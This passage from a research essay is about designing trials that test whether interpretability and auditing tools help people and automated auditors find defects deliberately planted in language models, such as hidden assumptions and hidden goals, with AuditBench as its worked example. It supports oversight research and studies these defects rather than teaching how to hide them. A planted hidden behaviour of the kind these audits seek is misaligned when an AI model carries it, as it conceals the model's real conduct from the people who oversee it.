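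Google DeepMind tested for false alarms by giving its agent two identical models to compare, and the agent occasionally reported differences anyway. An agent can also report a real difference that the researchers didn't plant. When the agent examined a Gemma 2 model with the same hidden assumption about gender, it missed the assumption but reported that the model's answers were shorter and less formatted, which seemed correct on spot checks. Researchers should therefore rerun the model to check an unexpected finding before they call it a false alarm.

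Auditors should also state how confident they are in each answer, because people can be badly wrong about whether a tool helped them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 programmers to estimate the effect of AI tools on their own work. Beforehand they expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they believed they had been 20% faster. The measurements showed that they had taken 19% longer. A study that relied on the participants' impressions would have recommended the tools. One way to score stated confidence is

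confidence score = average of (stated probability − result)²

where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the total before averaging, while one given with 60% confidence adds 0.36.

Finally, a study should test whether the diagnosis leads to a repair that works on new inputs. Researchers can give each diagnosis to a developer who does not know which tool produced it, then test the repaired model. Without this step, researchers may give full marks to a diagnosis such as "the model relies on the background", which is true of the cow classifier but doesn't tell a developer which photographs to add.

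### How many auditors

Suppose that 35% of auditors succeed without the tool, about the rate for chat alone in AuditBench, and that the tool raises this to 50%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. The number of auditors needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

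where *p*₁ is 0.35, *p*₂ is 0.50 and *p̄* is their average, 0.425. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. The expression in square brackets is 1.95, so *n* is 1.95² ÷ 0.15², or about 170 per group and 340 in all. The answer depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| Success without the tool | Success with the tool | Significance level | Auditors per group |
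|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 78% | 5% | 20 |
| 35% | 58% | 5% | 73 |
| 35% | 50% | 5% | 170 |
| 35% | 50% | 0.5% | 290 |
| 35% | 42.5% | 5% | 660 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the 0.5% level for new claims. The last row is also realistic, because the same paper reports that effects in the social and behavioural sciences typically shrink by more than half when other researchers repeat a study.

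Human studies of AI's effect on dangerous biological work have mostly been much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several, with 8, 10, 57 and 100 participants. With 20 auditors per group, a study would detect the rise from 35% to 50% only about one time in six. A significant result would also overstate the uplift, because the observed difference would have to be at least 31 points, about twice the true 15.

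A trial large enough for statistical power can also log how a tool changes people's behaviour. Researchers learned more from Parnin and Orso's logs of where people clicked than from the completion times. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe such changes in behaviour and not aim for statistical power at all, but a company cannot tell from a description of eight people whether to pay for a tool.

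#### Several audits per person

A trial needs fewer people if it uses a crossover design, in which each person audits one model with the tool and another without it. A skilled auditor tends to raise the success rates in both conditions, so differences in skill partly cancel out. If a person's two results have a correlation of 0.5, about 90 people are enough to detect the rise from 35% to 50%. If the results are unrelated, the trial needs about 170 people, which is still half as many as before.

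What people learn from the first audit can distort the results of the second. Someone who has used a sparse autoencoder to find a defect that appears only with certain users may think of testing different users in a later audit without it. If this experience raises their success rate without the tool from 35% to 45%, and half the participants have the tool first, the average success rate without it becomes 40%, and a true uplift of 15 points appears to be 10. Half the participants should start with the tool and half without it, and each model should appear equally often in both conditions. Researchers can also compare only the first audits, because the participants without the tool haven't used it yet, although this comparison has less statistical power.

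Participants who are new to a tool also get less help from it. Their first audit with an activation oracle, for example, partly measures how quickly they learn to use it, so they should practise on models that are not part of the trial.

A trial can go further and have each person look for many small defects. Becker and colleagues had only 16 programmers, who completed 246 tasks, and randomized whether AI was allowed on each task. In an audit, suppose each person looks for ten defects, five of them with the tool, and any two of that person's results have a correlation of 0.3. A trial with about 24 people could then detect the same rise, provided the tool helps everyone about equally.

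This saves on people but not on defects. If a tool's uplift varies between defects with a standard deviation of 20 points, the uncertainty that comes from the choice of *k* defects is

standard error = 20 ÷ √*k* points

With four defects this is 10 points, and with 25 it is 4 points, however many people take part. Researchers also need to plant the defects in different ways, because Szablewski and colleagues found that the training method alone can change how much a tool reveals. Using small defects has a drawback, since a tool that helps someone find ten simple faults in an afternoon may not help with one that takes a week.

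According to the guidelines, testing whether the tool helps one kind of auditor more than another requires about four times as many participants as testing its overall effect. A trial just large enough to measure average uplift therefore can't establish that novices benefit more than experts.

#### When people avoid the group without the tool

METR, which ran the trial of AI programming tools, started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It concluded that the results were unreliable, largely because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI (METR, 2026). Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

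An auditing trial can prevent some selection bias by assigning defects instead of letting participants choose their own work, though keen users of a tool may still decline to join. Some participants given the tool may ignore it, as automated auditors often did. Researchers should still count them in the tool group, because people who choose to use a tool may differ from those who don't, and the uplift from providing a tool depends partly on whether people use it.

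### Eight successes in 16 runs

AuditBench offers a good example of how to analyse such data, and how not to. On one of its models, the auditor succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder and in 1 of 16 with chat alone. Fisher's exact test asks how likely such a split would be if the tool made no difference. There were nine successes in 32 runs, and they could fall on any nine runs with equal probability. The chance that at least eight of them would fall on the 16 runs with the tool is

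(12,870 × 16 + 11,440) ÷ 28,048,800 ≈ 0.0077

Doubling this to allow for an equally large difference in the other direction gives *p* ≈ 0.016, which is below the usual 5% level.

The calculation is correct, but all 32 runs used the same target model. They are good evidence that this tool helps this auditor with this model, but weak evidence that it would help with other models.

The sparse autoencoder's result is also one of 672 such comparisons in AuditBench, which tests 12 added tools on 56 models. If no tool had any effect, up to ten comparisons could still reach a *p*-value this low by chance, about half of them in the tool's favour. A strict correction divides the 5% level by 672, which gives a threshold of 0.00007, and the sparse autoencoder's *p*-value is far above that. To meet that threshold, a tool would have needed 13 successes in 16 runs, compared with one for chat. The activation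 oracle had 14 on the same model, so its success there is hard to attribute to luck. Sheshadri and colleagues, however, presented the sparse autoencoder's result only as an illustration.

A sounder analysis treats each behaviour as one observation. Researchers calculate the uplift for each of the 14 behaviours, average the results, and use the spread among them to estimate the uncertainty. Counting all 56 models as independent would exaggerate the evidence, because four models share each behaviour. The activation oracle beat chat on 8 of 14 behaviours, which is weak evidence that it helps. If no behaviour ended in a tie, a tool no better than chat would win on at least eight about 40% of the time. A tool would need 12 wins for a simple count of wins and losses to be significant at the 5% level.

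Researchers can avoid cherry-picking examples by publicly stating the main outcome, the tools and the method of analysis before they collect data. They can still report surprising cases afterwards as ideas to test in the next trial.

### Testing in stages

Running a 340-person trial for every version of every tool is impractical. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed first testing whether a method is faithful to the model, then testing whether it is useful, with a simulated user before a real one. They also advised checking beforehand that ordinary diagnostics cannot do the job.

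In one example, a team suspects that an image model recognises tennis rackets by the player holding them. The team first checks that each explanation method measures what it is supposed to. It then creates some models that depend on the player and some that don't, and calculates how strongly each method's output points to the player. If this score separates the two kinds of model, data scientists try to use the same explanations to identify the models that depend on the player. The team then checks whether the scores correlated with the data scientists' success. If they did, later studies of this task can rely on the scores with more confidence.

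Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested a simulated user in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They trained a small program on the information participants would see and compared its accuracy with that of people recruited online, 20 for each type of explanation. One task was to detect the altered ages that Kaur and colleagues had planted in their census data, and the other was to judge whether raising one input would raise the model's output.

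| Explanation | Changed ages: program | Changed ages: people | Raised input: program | Raised input: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100% | 67.4% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Generalized additive model | 100% | 64.4% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| None | 67.3% | 40.7% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

The simulation identified the explanations that helped people most in both tasks, but it predicted the other results poorly. On the second task, the order of the three weaker conditions was reversed between people and the simulation, although the differences among them were not significant for people. The simulation was also far more accurate than people, so it can't predict how large the uplift will be. The study by Kaur and colleagues had no group without a tool, and the figures for changed ages add such a comparison. With training and feedback, people using SHAP detected the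 flaw more often than people who saw only the model's predictions.

For language models, a programme could have three stages:

1. Proxy metrics rule out tools whose output does not depend on the model or contains no evidence about known defects. This stage can cover dozens of versions.
2. Automated auditors measure the uplift of the remaining tools on many models, including clean ones, with the best black-box tools available in every condition.
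3. People use a few of the tools on a selection of the same models.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends a similar division for measuring the harm that people could do with AI, with cheap substitutes for human studies in routine monitoring and rigorous human studies for the most important cases. It also advises developers to report results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. An auditing trial should do the same, because if an automated auditor working alone finds more defects than a person with the tool, a company may prefer the automated auditor even if the tool helps people a lot.

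#### Checking the ranking

Each stage is useful only if it ranks tools in roughly the same order as the next one. Researchers cannot check this if they advance only the best-performing tools, because they never learn whether a rejected tool would have done well in the next stage. They should therefore also have people test at least one tool that did badly with agents.

A test needs at least four tools for complete agreement between two rankings to be significant at the 5% level. Two unrelated rankings agree completely half the time with two tools, one time in six with three, and one time in 24 with four. It also helps to choose tools whose results differed widely in the earlier stage, because Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn that small differences in a simulation may not carry over to people.

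The stages must also test the same thing. In AuditBench, the judge scored the sparse autoencoder, activation oracle and logit lens on their output from a single prompt, "What is your goal?", while the auditor received their output from 50 prompts. When the two stages disagree about one of these tools, the different prompts could be part of the reason.

### Are trials with people worth the cost?

A company that trains large models can afford expert trials, as long as only a few tools reach this stage. Each of Kim and colleagues' experts received $210 for a three-hour session. At that rate, paying 340 people for one session each would cost about $71,000, and a crossover trial with 90 people and two sessions each would cost about $38,000, not counting the researchers' time. Recruiting enough experts is harder, and Anthropic considers it nearly impossible. Researchers could instead train software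 engineers for a few days. The trial would then measure what the tool does for newly trained auditors, who may be the people a company would hire if it needed many audits.

The other objection is that the results go out of date. METR found that AI slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025, but by early 2026 it thought AI was probably speeding them up. A trial of an activation oracle could take a year, and by then there may be a better oracle and a different model to audit. Researchers can use the same versions of the oracle and the model throughout the trial to get a clear result, but this doesn't stop the result from going out of date.

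Some findings from a trial still apply after the tool is replaced. For example, the finding that developers read roughly five entries of a ranked list, in order, applies to any tool that produces such a list. A trial can also measure how well agents' results predict people's, and researchers could then test new versions of the tool on agents alone. That relationship will change as agents improve, so researchers will need to recheck it in a small test with people from time to time, perhaps whenever a new generation of models replaces the auditor.

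A trial with people is most worthwhile when a person still decides whether to release the model, and it should test that decision. Participants would read an agent's report, with or without the tool's output, and judge whether the report's conclusion is right. Reviewing a report takes less time than a full audit, so each person could judge many reports, including some with wrong conclusions.
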